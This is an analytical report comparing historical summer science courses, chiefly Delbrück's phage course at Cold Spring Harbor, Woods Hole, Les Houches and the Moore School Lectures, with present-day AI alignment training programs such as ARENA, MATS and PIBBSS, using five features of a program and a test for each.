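# Lessons from historical summer science courses for AI alignment training programs

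## The five features and how to tell whether a program has them

A residential summer course is a full-time course where scientists live for a few weeks at a laboratory or in a small town, away from their own institutions, and learn the methods of a field by using them. Many of the students are already researchers, often in another discipline. The most famous of these courses began in 1945 at Cold Spring Harbor, on Long Island, where the physicist Max Delbrück taught newcomers to work with bacteriophages (phages), the viruses that infect bacteria. It ran for 26 years in a row, according to the National Academy of Sciences' *Biographical Memoirs* (1993), and Delbrück meant it for physicists and biochemists as well as biologists.

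New fields used such courses because very few people knew the methods. Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory (1945) explained that it was offering the phage course because the number of investigators "intimately acquainted with the techniques of such work is exceedingly limited". The same shortage recurs whenever methods change quickly. In genomics, what a group leader learned as a doctoral student is often out of date by the time new students join the laboratory, so a single research group cannot train them (Barth, Handley and colleagues, 2023, *The history and organization of the Workshop on Population and Speciation Genomics*). A course brings together the few people who know the methods to teach students, who then take the methods home. Maloy (2024), in *Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory Courses in Phage and Bacterial Genetics*, credits the Cold Spring Harbor courses, and the laboratory manuals published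 alongside them, with spreading new experimental methods to laboratories around the world.

Alignment research aims to make AI systems pursue what people intend and to detect when they do not. Many newcomers to the field now train in programs similar to the older courses. They come from physics, neuroscience, philosophy or software engineering and spend one to three months learning alongside other newcomers. How much do these programs have in common with the older courses, and do the differences matter?

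### Alignment research and three of its training programs

Much alignment research studies language models, the kind of AI system behind chatbots. A language model takes in text and predicts what comes next, one small piece at a time. What it has learned is stored in its weights, usually billions of numbers that training adjusts to improve the predictions. Fine-tuning is further training on a smaller, more specific set of examples, which changes the weights and so the model's behavior. A company might fine-tune a general model on medical questions. An alignment researcher might fine-tune one to give false answers, then use this known fault to test detection methods. Some developers publish their weights, so anyone can download, run and modify these "open-weight" models. Others keep the weights private and only let outsiders send in text and read the replies.

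Two branches of the research come up often. Interpretability is the study of a model's internal computations. An evaluation is a test of what a model can do or tends to do, such as whether it can break into a computer network or whether it answers honestly under pressure.

ARENA, the Alignment Research Engineer Accelerator, is a four-to-five-week course in London. Around 30 participants at a time work in pairs through the same programming exercises on interpretability, evaluations and other topics. The course ends with a one-week research project.

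MATS (from "ML Alignment & Theory Scholars") is a research fellowship of 10 to 12 weeks, held mainly in Berkeley with a smaller group in London. Each fellow does a research project under one or more mentors, many of whom work at AI companies or alignment organizations. MATS's *Summer 2026* announcement puts that cohort at 120 fellows and 100 mentors. In 2026, MATS moved to three cohorts a year.

PIBBSS is a three-month fellowship for researchers from fields that study complex or intelligent behavior, such as neuroscience, evolutionary biology or political theory. Each of the roughly 20 fellows has a mentor and works on a project that connects their field to AI safety. The organization that runs the fellowship is now called Principles of Intelligence, or PrincInt, but the fellowship has kept the old name.

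### Five features and a test for each

Five features of the phage course are worth checking for in other programs: a shared core method, a standard experimental system, hands-on practice, senior mentors in residence, and bonds among the cohort. Nobody has shown that these five features, rather than others, explain what the course achieved, but there is some independent support for choosing them. Barth and colleagues trace their workshop to the teaching tradition of the Marine Biological Laboratory at Woods Hole, Massachusetts. They summarize that tradition as extensive access to faculty, isolation that encourages networking and intensive study, and specialized instruction that universities do not normally offer. Their summary plainly includes mentors and cohort bonds, and the specialized instruction is close to a core method.

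A shared core method is one set of procedures that every participant learns, in the same order where one procedure builds on another. A program's timetable usually shows whether it has one. *Ten Years of the Synthetic Biology Summer Course at Cold Spring Harbor* (Haynes, Andrews and colleagues, 2024) describes a more recent course in which three sections of students rotate through the same four classes in different orders. The students lose little by this because the four topics are independent. The course also shows that a field can teach a common core before it has settled its techniques. Its founders thought that synthetic biology, unlike yeast genetics, had no well-established techniques to teach, so they picked four topics, taught them to everyone in the first week, and left themselves free to swap topics as the field changed.

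Hands-on practice means that participants run experiments themselves, setting them up, carrying them out and working out what the results show. Watching a demonstration or reading a paper does not count. In alignment, running an experiment mostly means writing code to train or alter a model, feed it inputs and measure what comes out. Some participants do research that involves no experiments. MATS, for example, has theory and policy tracks as well as an empirical one, and a proof or a policy analysis may well be the right kind of practice for fellows in those tracks. The test still counts only experiments, so a program in which only some participants run them gets a middling grade.

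A mentor in residence is a senior researcher who works on site and is available on most days. The test is how many hours a week the mentor is available, which is easy to confuse with the hours of scheduled meetings that programs tend to publish. MATS tells fellows to expect at least one hour a week with their mentor, plus written messages. Fellows who join the Alignment Research Center, a participating group, have a similar weekly meeting, but they work in the center's offices and probably spend about a quarter of their time collaborating with other researchers or learning about their work. This arrangement gives fellows far more access, even though it looks nearly the same on a timetable. Teaching assistants count only if they lead research of their own. Research managers, the MATS staff who coach fellows on planning, progress and obstacles, do not count because their job is separate from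 the scientific mentoring.

Cohort bonds are ties among participants that outlast the program. Evidence of them comes later, in joint papers, organizations that alumni founded together, or recurring meetings, such as those phage researchers held at Cold Spring Harbor every year from 1950 to 1981. Goodwill on the last day is weak evidence. ARENA reported that participants in its May and June 2026 course rated the shared building where they worked 9.4 out of 10 on average, which is encouraging but doesn't show whether they will still be working together in 2028.

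The remaining feature is a standard experimental system, meaning materials and conditions that separate research groups agree to use so that they can compare their results. The test is whether separate groups actually use the same materials. This feature is explained further below, and the table lists the criteria for each grade.

| Feature | Present | Partial | Absent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared core method | Every participant learns the same main procedures | Participants share a few sessions, or only those in one track learn the same procedures | Each participant learns whatever the project requires |
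| Standard experimental system | Participants work with materials that separate research groups have agreed to use | Everyone in the program uses the same materials, but outside groups have no agreement to do so | Each project chooses its own materials |
| Hands-on practice | Every participant runs experiments | Some participants run experiments | Participants only read, listen and discuss |
| Mentor in residence | A senior researcher works on site on most days | A senior researcher meets each participant weekly but is not on site on most days | Participants meet senior researchers only at talks or by chance |
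| Cohort bonds | Joint papers, organizations or regular meetings recur across cohorts | A few cases exist, or only participants' own accounts | The public record holds no sign of them |

An "absent" in the last row is weaker evidence than an "absent" in any other row, because a young program has not had time to produce joint papers, and alumni who call each other every week leave no public record. The grades also don't add up to a score, because some features matter less to some programs. A fellowship for philosophers has less use for a shared laboratory drill than a course for engineers does, and its organizers may have left it out on purpose.

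### A standard inside one program and a standard across the field

A program can give all its participants the same materials without changing what anyone uses outside it. Organizers of the genomics workshop that Barth and colleagues run once prepared more than 60 USB drives before each course so that every participant would have the same software and data. Now they build one virtual machine, a simulated computer that runs in a data center, and launch an identical copy for each person. After two weeks, the participants return to their own laboratories, which have no obligation to use the same data or tools.

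The phage researchers had an agreement that bound the laboratories themselves. Until 1944 most of them worked with phages and bacteria they had isolated on their own, which, according to the National Academy of Sciences memoir of Delbrück, made it almost impossible to build up comparable knowledge. If two laboratories got different numbers, there was no good way to tell whether the cause was the virus, the bacterium or the method. Delbrück then negotiated what became known as the phage treaty, under which the researchers would concentrate on seven phages, T1 to T7, that all infect the same host, strain B of the bacterium *E. coli*.

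Sharing the same bacterium and viruses let researchers check one group's claim against another's results, as a small project from the summer of 1945 shows. Milislav Demerec and Ugo Fano, at the Carnegie Institution's genetics department, had cataloged the mutations that make strain B resistant to the seven phages, and their results suggested that each mutation occurs independently of the others. To test this more strictly, Joseph Reynolds of Vanderbilt University exposed strain B to one phage, kept a bacterium that survived, exposed its descendants to another phage, and repeated the process through five mutations until the strain resisted all seven. According to the Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory report, every step matched a mutation in the Demerec and Fano catalog, and the frequencies seemed to agree too, except for resistance to T2, which is very rare in the original strain. If the two groups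 had used different strains, a mismatch would have been hard to interpret.

In alignment, a popular curriculum gives more people a shared core method but doesn't standardize the field's experimental materials. ARENA's exercises are used well beyond London. TARA, a part-time program in the Asia-Pacific region, teaches the ARENA curriculum in Saturday sessions over 14 weeks. *Lessons from organizing a technical AI safety bootcamp* describes a Finnish course for 12 people that drew on the same curriculum for five weeks of remote teaching. Graduates of these courses have done many of the same exercises, but the research groups they join may use different models, fine-tuning data and ways of scoring answers. When they do, the groups' results are about as hard to compare as those of the phage workers before 1944.

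Convergence by habit is harder to judge than teaching, but it also earns a "partial". Several groups may use the same open-weight model because it is free and convenient, which will make some of their results comparable. But without an agreement on conditions, the comparison can fail on details that nobody thought to hold fixed. No program can therefore earn "present" for this feature by its own efforts. The organizers can teach a standard that the field has adopted, or help negotiate one, but the research groups have to agree to it.

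### What the record can support

Nobody appears to have published a comparison between the phage course and alignment training. The essay *Building Big Science from the Bottom-Up* comes closest. It argues that AI safety lacks the coordination of "big science", including centralized infrastructure such as CERN, the European particle physics laboratory. CERN is a shared facility, while the phage treaty was an agreement about which viruses to use in experiments, so they suggest quite different remedies. The comparison in this report is therefore its own inference from historical records and the programs' descriptions of themselves.

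The main weakness in the evidence is that a selective course will have successful alumni whether or not it taught them anything. ARENA received 571 applications for its May and June 2026 course, and 26 people finished it. At the end, six of them had full-time jobs in AI safety or alignment waiting, all secured before the course began. MATS states that 75% of its pre-2026 alumni now work in AI alignment, transparency and security. Its current applicants take a reasoning test and, in the empirical track, a coding assessment that can take three to five hours. Mentors then review the applicants. Many of the people who pass such a process were probably heading for the field already.

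The older courses have the same problem. Pollock (2004), in *Talking Science*, writes that the phage course trained many of the leaders of molecular genetics. This is true, but it is weak evidence of what the training did for them. The National Academy of Sciences memoir reports that at least 30 of some 130 students in the first ten courses became recognized phage workers or bacterial geneticists, and concludes only that "their initial interest must at least have been confirmed".

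Random assignment would separate the effect of teaching from that of selection, but none of these programs seems to have tried it. Organizers could admit half of the applicants near the cut-off by lottery, then compare what the two halves are doing a few years later. ARENA has roughly twenty applicants for every place, so it could easily fill the second group. Until someone runs such a trial, the grades can describe what a program contains, because its timetable doesn't depend on how good the students are. It is much harder to tell whether a given feature made anyone a better researcher, and alumni careers alone are not enough evidence.

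## The phage course at Cold Spring Harbor

Doctors in the 1920s and 1930s hoped to cure infections with phages, but the results were mostly disappointing. By the mid-1930s basic research on phages had nearly died out too, as Delbrück recalled in his preface to Adams's *Bacteriophages* (1959). Delbrück wanted to use phages to find out how genes copy themselves, because phages multiply fast and are easy to count. One phage infects a bacterium, and within about half an hour the bacterium bursts and releases a hundred or more new phages. From 1941 Delbrück spent nearly every summer at Cold Spring Harbor, where the microbiologist Salvador Luria and a few others often joined him. According to the National Academy of Sciences memoir, Luria was probably the first to suggest that a course could recruit more people.

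### Three weeks in the summer of 1945

The first course ran from July 23 to August 11, 1945. The best record of it is the Long Island Biological Association's *Annual Report of the Biological Laboratory* (1945), which reprints the outline that the laboratory mailed to prospective students. The organizers wanted to introduce scientists to recent methods and interest them in research on bacterial viruses. The only prerequisites were multiplying and dividing large numbers, elementary calculus and the properties of exponential functions, and an admission test covered all three. Physicists and chemists could therefore apply without any background in biology.

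Six people enrolled. Stuart Mudd was a professor of bacteriology at the University of Pennsylvania and a director of the association. Rollin Hotchkiss and Herman Kalckar were research associates at medical institutes in New York. Martha Baylor and Phyllis Margaretten came from the chemistry department of the University of Illinois, and T. Sigurgeirsson came from Iceland on a Rockefeller Foundation fellowship. Margaretten was the only one listed as a graduate student.

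Delbrück taught the course with two assistants, A. H. Doermann and Joseph Reynolds, so there was one teacher for every two students. All three teachers were doing their own research at the laboratory that summer, in the same building as the course, so the students had senior mentors in residence. Some of the students were fairly senior themselves. During the course, Hotchkiss gave one of the laboratory's weekly lectures, on antibiotics, and Kalckar gave the next, on methods for studying nucleic acids.

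The students had nine half-days in the laboratory, on Mondays, Wednesdays and Fridays. On the days in between they had nine more half-days to work out and discuss what their experiments showed. The organizers warned them to plan no other work. This was the program for the laboratory periods:

| Period | Planned experiments |
|---|---|
| 1 | Grow a stock of phage and count the phages in it; collect bacteria that survive a heavy dose of phage; isolate a new phage from feces |
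| 2 | Watch bacteria burst under the microscope; regrow the surviving bacteria |
| 3 | Inactivate phages with antiserum and classify them by their reactions; regrow the surviving bacteria again |
| 4 | Test those bacteria for resistance to several phages; look for mutant phages that can infect a wider range of bacteria |
| 5 | Run a rough one-step growth experiment |
| 6 | Apply antiserum to phages that have already attached to bacteria; grow phages on mixed strains of bacteria that help tell them apart |
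| 7 | Run a precise one-step growth experiment |
| 8 | Repeat it with several phages per bacterium |
| 9 | Infect bacteria with two kinds of phage at once |

Antiserum is serum from an immunized animal, and its antibodies disable the phage that the animal was exposed to.

The order of the phage course mattered because later work depended on earlier work. The bacteria that students collected on the first Monday had to be regrown twice before anyone could test them in the second week. Students could understand Period 9 only if they could already tell two phages apart on the same plate. Unlike the synthetic biology students, the phage students could not have started in the third week.

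Much of the material was also new. As the National Academy of Sciences memoir recounts, it was only in 1943 that Luria and Delbrück published their proof that bacteria become resistant to phage by mutation. The class was isolating resistant mutants in its first period. The last experiment covered a problem Delbrück was still working on. When two different phages infect the same bacterium, usually only one of them multiplies. Delbrück called this mutual exclusion, and he spent part of that summer looking for exceptions.

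Several students stayed on for small research projects. Baylor and Sigurgeirsson worked with Reynolds to test whether a desk-sized electron microscope, on loan from the Radio Corporation of America, was good enough for photographing phages. At most 5% of their pictures were usable, and they advised against using the microscope. Margaretten took one of the new phages that the class had isolated and tried to bring it under experimental control. The section on costs below discusses the important lesson about standardization from her project.

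### The one-step growth experiment

Students were to do three versions of the experiment that best shows the phage workers' shared core method. Ellis and Delbrück (1939) used this experiment in *The Growth of Bacteriophage* to measure how long a phage takes to multiply inside a bacterium (the latent period) and how many new phages the bacterium releases on average (the burst size).

Counting phages every few minutes after adding them to a flask of bacteria shows their number rising, but the rise is hard to interpret because the bacteria burst at different moments and the new phages infect other bacteria straight away, so several generations soon overlap. The one-step experiment follows a single generation of phages by infecting the bacteria within a few minutes and then diluting them so heavily that the new phages hardly ever meet another bacterium.

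The counting relies on plaques. Bacteria spread over a dish of nutrient jelly grow into a cloudy film. A phage on the dish infects one bacterium, its offspring infect the neighbors, and after some hours they leave a clear hole in the film, called a plaque. An infected bacterium that has not yet burst also makes one plaque, because all its phages come out at the same spot. If it bursts in the tube before the researcher takes the sample, its phages scatter and each makes a separate plaque. The plaque count therefore stays level during the latent period and then jumps by a factor equal to the burst size.

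Adams works through an example with phage T2 and strain B of *E. coli*, in broth at 37 °C:

1. Mix one phage with every ten bacteria and wait five minutes. About 80% of the phages attach.
2. Dilute the mixture tenfold into antiserum for another five minutes. The antiserum disables about 95% of the phages that are still loose but leaves the attached ones alone. Without this step, loose phages would add plaques to the early counts, and the burst size would come out too small.
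3. Dilute again, until each sample contains about 100 infected bacteria. Prepare a second, much weaker tube for later, when plates from the first would have too many plaques to count.
4. Plate a sample every minute or two, and count the plaques once they have grown.

Samples taken from the first tube at 15, 17, 19 and 21 minutes gave 98, 105, 93 and 110 plaques, an average of 101.5. No bacteria had burst yet, so this average is the number of infected bacteria in a sample. The count was 520 at 23 minutes and about 4,000 at 25 minutes. The latent period was therefore between 21 and 23 minutes.

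The second tube gave 38 plaques at 24 minutes and 52 at 26 minutes. Set against the 4,000 from the first tube at 25 minutes, these counts fit a second tube 100 times weaker than the first. From 32 minutes on its counts leveled off at 110, 123, 114, 98, 107 and 115, an average of about 111. Multiplying by 100 puts both tubes on the same scale:

burst size = (111 × 100) ÷ 101.5 ≈ 110 phages per bacterium

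The admission test makes more sense after this calculation. Students had to keep track of several dilutions in a row, and a slip of a factor of ten would have ruined the answer. They also needed exponentials, because phages land on bacteria at random. If there are *n* attached phages per bacterium on average, the share of bacteria with exactly *r* phages follows the Poisson formula:

P(*r*) = *n*ʳ e⁻ⁿ ÷ *r*!

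In the example, *n* is 0.08 (80% of one phage for every ten bacteria). The formula gives 92.3% of bacteria with no phage, 7.4% with one and 0.3% with two or more. Only about 4% of the infected bacteria have more than one phage, so the experiment measures what a single phage can do. At *n* = 5, nearly every bacterium is infected and only 3% have exactly one phage. Changing *n* separates the single infections of period 7 from the multiple infections of period 8.

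The formula also works in reverse, so a researcher can learn how many phages attached without counting them. Bacteria that escape infection form colonies, which are easy to count. Adams gives a case where 45% of the bacteria escaped. Since P(0) = e⁻ⁿ, *n* must be 0.8, and with equal numbers of phages and bacteria at the start, 80% of the phages must have attached.

Once students could do this, they could vary one condition at a time, such as the broth, a drug or the number of phages, and see whether the latent period or the burst size changed. They needed only tubes, pipettes, dishes, a warm bath and some antiserum, all of which were cheap. Adams went through the method in detail in his book because, about twenty years after Ellis and Delbrück's paper, some phage workers still had not grasped its significance. Publishing the method had not been enough, which is a fair argument for teaching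 a core method at the bench.

### What the phage treaty made comparable

Ellis and Delbrück had found an average burst of about 60 phages per bacterium, with single bursts ranging from a few to about 200. Adams's example gives 110. Temperature probably doesn't explain the gap, because Ellis and Delbrück found that it didn't affect the average. They had worked with a phage they isolated themselves, so the virus, the bacterium, the broth or the technique could be responsible.

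The treaty of 1944 removed two of these unknowns, the virus and the bacterium. Measurements of the latent period show the benefit. In the Long Island Biological Association's report for 1945, Doermann gives a latent period of 21 to 25 minutes for T2 on strain B. Adams's figures, from a manual he first published in 1950, fall within that range. A disagreement would have given researchers something definite to investigate.

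The agreement also kept the material available. Much of the earlier research used unclassified phages that had often since been lost, so no one could repeat it. Demerec and Fano had collected T1 to T7, which at first had only their ability to infect strain B in common. The seven turned out to fall into four groups: T1 by itself, T5 by itself, T3 with T7, and T2 with T4 and T6. Delbrück (1946), in *Bacterial viruses or bacteriophages*, reported that electron microscope pictures and reactions to antiserum sorted them in exactly the same way.

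Delbrück's work on mutual exclusion shows why it was useful to have both closely related and unrelated phages in the set. Alfred Hershey had discovered that the effect broke down between T2 and a mutant of T2. Delbrück confirmed this and found the same for T4 and its mutant: practically every bacterium that took in both phages released both. He then examined the other pairs. The seven phages can form 21 pairs, and he had bacteria suitable for telling the two phages apart in 16 of them. Fourteen of these showed complete or almost complete exclusion. The exceptions were T2 with T4 and T4 with T6, which are related phages, and for T4 with T6 only about 3% of the bacteria released both. So exclusion was weakest between the closest relatives. Delbrück could repeat Hershey's result and find the broader pattern because they used the same phages.

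The treaty covered phages and bacteria, but techniques needed standardizing too. Giuseppe Bertani, a phage geneticist of the period, recalls in *Lysogeny at Mid-Twentieth Century* (2004) that Delbrück was just as outspoken about techniques. The course was the obvious place to teach them, and it probably also spread the treaty. The 1945 outline doesn't list the phages by number, but the students who stayed on that summer photographed T2, T4, T5 and T6, and used strain B. A newcomer who had learned how T2 behaves on strain B had a good reason to keep using both after going home. No record shows how many did so because of the course, and some surely adopted the T phages from reading papers.

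People who never attended the course could use Adams's manual, which Delbrück called "easily the paper most often referred to" in the phage literature. Authors wrote that they had used the methods described by Adams, so they didn't have to describe them at length.

In his 1946 review, Delbrück named four main causes of recent progress in the field: the one-step growth experiment, the concentration on a small group of viruses, the proof about resistant mutants, and the electron microscope. He had contributed to three of the four, so he was not a neutral judge, and the treaty was only two years old when he wrote. But the exclusion experiments do support his view that a common set of phages was valuable.

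### The students and what kept them together

The course had taught well over 400 students, many of them from abroad, by the time it ended in 1970. The first ten classes averaged about 13 students, and later ones were larger. At least 30 students from those first ten classes, nearly a quarter, became recognized phage workers or bacterial geneticists, though selection may explain part of that.

Thirty people made a big difference to a field this small. Delbrück estimated in 1958 that perhaps 100 people were doing basic research on phages. If all 30 were still working on phages then, they would have been close to a third of the field, even without counting anyone from later courses. The true share was probably lower, since some of the 30 were bacterial geneticists. Delbrück also valued the course because many other students went back to neighboring fields able to read phage papers critically,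 which he thought had brought phage research out of its isolation.

Former students kept the course going. Delbrück was the principal instructor for only the first three years. Mark Adams, of New York University, took the course in 1946 and taught it every summer but two until he died in 1956. In the early 1950s Delbrück's interests moved to how organisms sense light, and a course that depended on him alone might well have ended then.

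Former students also sent new ones. The physicist Leo Szilard took the course in 1947. In an oral history (Lark, 2015), the biologist Karl Gordon Lark recalled visiting Szilard's laboratory as a young man looking for direction, where he was advised to spend a summer at Cold Spring Harbor. Lark wrote to Demerec, the laboratory's director, and asked for a job to cover the tuition. Demerec had no jobs but forwarded the letter to Adams, who accepted Lark about a week later.

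The course lasted only three weeks and was only part of what brought phage workers together. Many of them spent whole summers at the laboratory. James Watson, who arrived in 1948 as Luria's doctoral student, later said that the summer had set his approach to science, and remembered Gunther Stent and Seymour Benzer being there too. Delbrück also organized phage meetings. Only eight people attended the first, at Nashville in 1947, including Doermann and Hershey. After two more meetings in Nashville, he moved them to Cold Spring Harbor, where they grew to hundreds of participants and continued for eleven years after the course ended.

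Adams's book may be the strongest evidence of these ties. When he died at 44, he had drafted all but four chapters, and many of the drafts needed work. Hotchkiss, from the class of 1945, sat on the committee that decided how to finish the book and helped edit the section on methods. Other specialists wrote the missing chapters. Fourteen people revised the rest, including Delbrück, Hershey, Bertani, Watson, Stent and Benzer. Some of them knew each other from the summers or the meetings instead of the course, so the course doesn't deserve all the credit. A program that copied only the three weeks of teaching would probably produce weaker bonds.

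### What standardizing cost

Margaretten's summer project exposed one drawback within a year of the treaty. She wanted to know whether the phage from the class, which she called TPM, was related to any of the T phages, and how it behaved on the mutants of strain B. She made little progress on either question. TPM made no plaques if the jelly in the dish was a little too thin, unless she doubled the broth in it. It made none without salt, and fewer with 0.5% salt than with 1%. In liquid, a T phage would have cleared the culture and left a rich stock of new phages, but TPM at first cleared nothing. Adding magnesium chloride helped, but the clearest cultures contained fewer phages than some cloudier ones. By the end of the summer she could say only that TPM did not seem closely related to the T phages.

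In her report, she inferred from this that phages that behave well in the laboratory may do so because researchers have selected them, since "difficult" ones "are likely to be thrown out at an early stage". Researchers usually isolated a new phage by growing it in liquid until the culture cleared, so they always got phages that clear liquid cultures. TPM came from a plaque on a dish, so it was sure to make plaques under the right conditions but might not do anything else conveniently. She concluded that finding the full variety of phages would require both methods.

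A standard set inherits this bias, and everyone who adopts the set shares it. Seven laboratories that all use T2 may agree about something that is true only of T2 and its relatives, whereas if each picked its own phage, one might choose something awkward and learn from it. After describing how phages multiply, Adams warned that his account applied to T2 and related phages, and that the details might be quite different for others.

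The most serious case is lysogeny, in which some phages infect a bacterium without killing it. Their genetic material joins the bacterium's own, and the bacterium copies it every time it divides. In perhaps one cell in a million per generation, the phage becomes active again and the cell bursts. The T phages generally kill what they infect, so a researcher could study them for years without seeing any of this. Bertani, whose own work in 1951 helped revive the study of lysogeny, makes this point. He thinks that restricting materials and techniques helps laboratories and generations of scientists work together, but that in excess it will "defer some discoveries".

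There is some reason to think the course deferred lysogeny. The 1945 course had no experiment on it. In his 1946 review, Delbrück pointed out ambiguities in how people defined it. That year he also described a different process that can look similar, in which a contaminating phage survives by infecting the occasional susceptible mutant in a resistant culture. That process does occur, and people did confuse it with lysogeny. Still, a newcomer who learned about phages from Delbrück in those years would have had little encouragement to work on dormant phages.

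The neglect was much older than the treaty. Félix d'Herelle, who gave phages their name, refused to accept that bacteria could carry a phage as part of their heredity. Frank Macfarlane Burnet and Margot McKie argued in 1929 that they did. In 1936 L. E. den Dooren de Jong heated bacterial spores to temperatures that kill free phages, and the cultures that grew from the spores still produced phage, so the phage must have survived inside. Researchers at the Pasteur Institute in Paris studied lysogeny in the 1920s and 1930s, but many of them explained it by a Lamarckian theory of heredity, in which organisms pass on changes they acquire from their surroundings. A dispute over whether living bacteria secrete phages or have to burst to release them lasted until 1950, when André Lwoff and Antoinette Gutmann isolated single bacteria under a microscope and saw that phages appeared only when a cell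 burst.

Good evidence for lysogeny had therefore been available for fifteen years before the treaty, and the revival began six years after it, so the treaty can account for at most six years of delay. It probably accounts for less, because phage research had shrunk so much by the late 1930s that few people were available to study lysogeny anyway, and because Lwoff's group in Paris went ahead regardless of what Delbrück's circle was doing. Delbrück himself published on lysogenic bacteria with Jean Weigle in 1951. The treaty seems to have kept some American researchers away from lysogeny for a few years, but it would be too strong to say that it held up the discovery.

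Researchers also found a remedy that kept standards in place. They added phages that can lie dormant, such as lambda, P1 and P2, to the common stock, and these became standard materials for studying lysogeny, as T1 to T7 were for studying infections that kill the bacterium.

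## Courses that had only some of the features

The phage course had all five features, so we can't tell from its history which ones it needed. Other well-known courses lacked one or more. The comparison is rough because they also differed from the phage course in subject, length and purpose. But if a course did well without a feature, that feature can't be essential everywhere.

### Many organisms at Woods Hole

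The Physiology course at the Marine Biological Laboratory in Woods Hole has run since the 1890s without settling on a standard organism. It lasts seven weeks and takes about 28 students. Since 2004 the directors have drawn roughly half of them from cell biology and half from physics, engineering and computing. Vale, DeRisi and colleagues (2012) report in *Interdisciplinary Graduate Training in Teaching Labs* that the course runs about 14 hours a day, six days a week.

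The first six days are a "boot camp", with two days each on biochemistry, microscopy and programming. Computational scientists dissect the optic lobes of squid, and biologists write code that finds structures in pictures of cells. The aim is to make students willing to work outside their own discipline for the rest of the summer, since two days is too short to make them experts.

Each student then joins three research projects in turn, with 11 days of work on each and a day for presentations. Faculty members bring questions they usually haven't tried to answer in their own laboratories, and two to four students from different backgrounds work on each one. The students see the faculty in the laboratory every day. So the course has a shared core method, hands-on practice and mentors in residence, but each project uses its own materials.

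In a 2008 course project, instructors asked two graduate students, David Courson and Lindsay Moore, to find out how P granules form. These clumps of protein and RNA in worm embryos had puzzled biologists for more than 25 years. The students filmed the granules and saw them collide and merge like drops of liquid, according to the Marine Biological Laboratory's *What Lava Lamps and Vinaigrette Can Teach Us About Cell Biology*. Anthony Hyman, who was on the faculty, and Clifford Brangwynne, a teaching assistant, continued the work after the course and published it in *Science* in 2009. Biologists soon began asking whether other cell structures without membranes form the same way.

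The lack of a standard organism did little harm, perhaps partly because anyone could watch the films and then look for merging droplets in other cells, without having to reconcile two laboratories' numbers. The other reason is that the worm, *C. elegans*, was already a standard organism that laboratories around the world had shared for decades. The course had no standard of its own, but its instructors brought standards from their home fields, so it is weaker evidence against standardization than it first appears.

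The 2008 project was also an exception. Vale and colleagues counted 23 research papers between 2005 and 2012 that credited the course. Of 176 students they polled, 78 (44%) had continued working on something they first encountered there. That is a high figure for projects that lasted less than two weeks, but it is self-reported, and they acknowledge that nobody has rigorously evaluated the course's effect on careers.

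James Spudich's account of the course in the 1960s gives some idea of what such an effect might look like. He spent the summers of 1962 and 1963 there, just as he was finishing a chemistry degree. *One must reconstitute the functions of interest from purified proteins* (Spudich, 2024) lists eight senior instructors and 31 students for 1963, with Herman Kalckar, from the first phage class, among the consultants and guest lecturers. Subjects included the physical chemistry of proteins, bacterial genetics and microscopy. One of the instructors, Andrew Szent-Györgyi, introduced Spudich to muscle research, and Spudich later developed widely used methods for watching muscle proteins move. He also credits Woods Hole with his unusual decision to train in both genetics and structural biology after his doctorate. This is one successful scientist's memory of events sixty years earlier, and he was hardly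 an average student, since his undergraduate work led to three papers. But he can name the instructor and the subject that changed his direction, which is more specific than most praise for summer courses.

The evidence for cohort bonds is better, because former students return to teach, as in the phage course. Brangwynne was a student in 2006, a teaching assistant in 2008, and now directs the course with Amy Gladfelter, who was a student in 1998. The Marine Biological Laboratory's *For MBL Course Directors, It’s a Labor of Love* describes several other courses there that are directed by former students.

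### Lectures at Les Houches and in Philadelphia

The summer school at Les Houches, in the French Alps, taught theoretical physics without experiments. Cécile Morette, later Cécile DeWitt, founded it in 1951, when she was in her twenties. She recalled in *Les Houches Summer School* (Europhysics News, 1969) that in France after the war, a physics graduate who wanted to do research could not easily follow the latest papers or find anyone to explain them.

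The physicist Bryce DeWitt, whom she married, attended the first session and described it that December in the magazine of the American Institute of Physics. About 25 students from eleven countries stayed for eight weeks in chalets and converted granaries. They had three hours of lectures every morning and study groups or seminars most afternoons. The three longest courses covered quantum mechanics, quantum field theory and low-energy nuclear physics. Even experimental methods were taught through lectures. Students could skip any lecture, though few did.

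Twelve physicists lectured that summer, including Wolfgang Pauli, Emilio Segrè and Victor Weisskopf. Most stayed for only part of the eight weeks, but they ate and lived with the students while they were there. Pauli came back every year and helped plan the program. In 1954 Enrico Fermi, already beginning to feel ill, gave all his time to students who wanted to continue the discussions from his lectures.

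Les Houches could probably manage without experiments or a standard experimental system because it taught theoretical physics. Theorists share the language of mathematics and can check each other's derivations with pencil and paper, whereas biologists need the same phage to check each other's measurements of burst size.

Les Houches had its clearest effect on universities. By 1958 many European universities were teaching the basic courses themselves, so the school switched to a different advanced topic each year, starting with the many-body problem. Universities might have started teaching the basic courses anyway as quantum mechanics became more familiar. The school's influence on other schools is better supported. *Cécile Morette and the Les Houches summer school for theoretical physics* (Verschueren, 2019) traces how the school became an international model. It still runs summer sessions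 of four to five weeks, partly for people starting in a new field.

The Moore School Lectures on electronic computers happened only once, at the University of Pennsylvania from July 8 to August 31, 1946. Engineers there had built ENIAC, a large electronic computer for the US Army, and were designing its successor, EDVAC. Unlike ENIAC, EDVAC would keep its instructions in the same memory as its data, so users could change the program without rewiring the machine. Few people outside the project understood how to build such a computer.

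The 1946 Moore School course had 48 lectures. According to the University of Manchester's *The 1946 Moore School Lectures*, 28 people from 20 organizations attended, with lectures in the morning and informal seminars in the afternoon. They were experienced engineers and mathematicians, including Claude Shannon of Bell Laboratories. Participants did not build anything during the course. The organizers had meant to leave out ENIAC because its design was already out of date, but the participants were about to build computers and apparently wanted to study one that worked. They asked to learn about ENIAC, and the staff added several lectures on it.

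The EDVAC proposals gave participants a shared principle but not a standard machine, and engineering problems were still open when the course ended. The last lectures presented five different designs. Some handled the digits of a number one after another, and others handled them all at once. There was also no agreement about memory. One option stored digits as pulses of sound in tubes of mercury, and others stored them as electric charge inside vacuum tubes.

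Several of the organizations represented there went on to build computers. The best known is EDSAC, which Maurice Wilkes and his team at Cambridge had running by May 1949. The lectures may have helped Wilkes build it faster, but travel problems meant that he arrived only for the last two weeks of the course, and by that August he had already decided to build a machine on EDVAC principles with mercury memory.

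The computer at Manchester makes the course look even less essential. The hardest part of the machine was its memory. Freddie Williams, the engineer who developed it, had visited the Moore School but did not take the course. He stored digits on cathode-ray tubes, which he knew from wartime radar. The Manchester machine went into regular service before EDSAC did. It is an imperfect counterexample, because Max Newman, who held the Manchester grant, had sent someone to the lectures.

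Participants certainly got the material earlier than readers did. The Moore School did not publish the last two volumes of lectures until June 1948, so anyone who relied on the printed version waited nearly two years for the material on complete machines. Six of the fifteen lectures in the final volume left no record.

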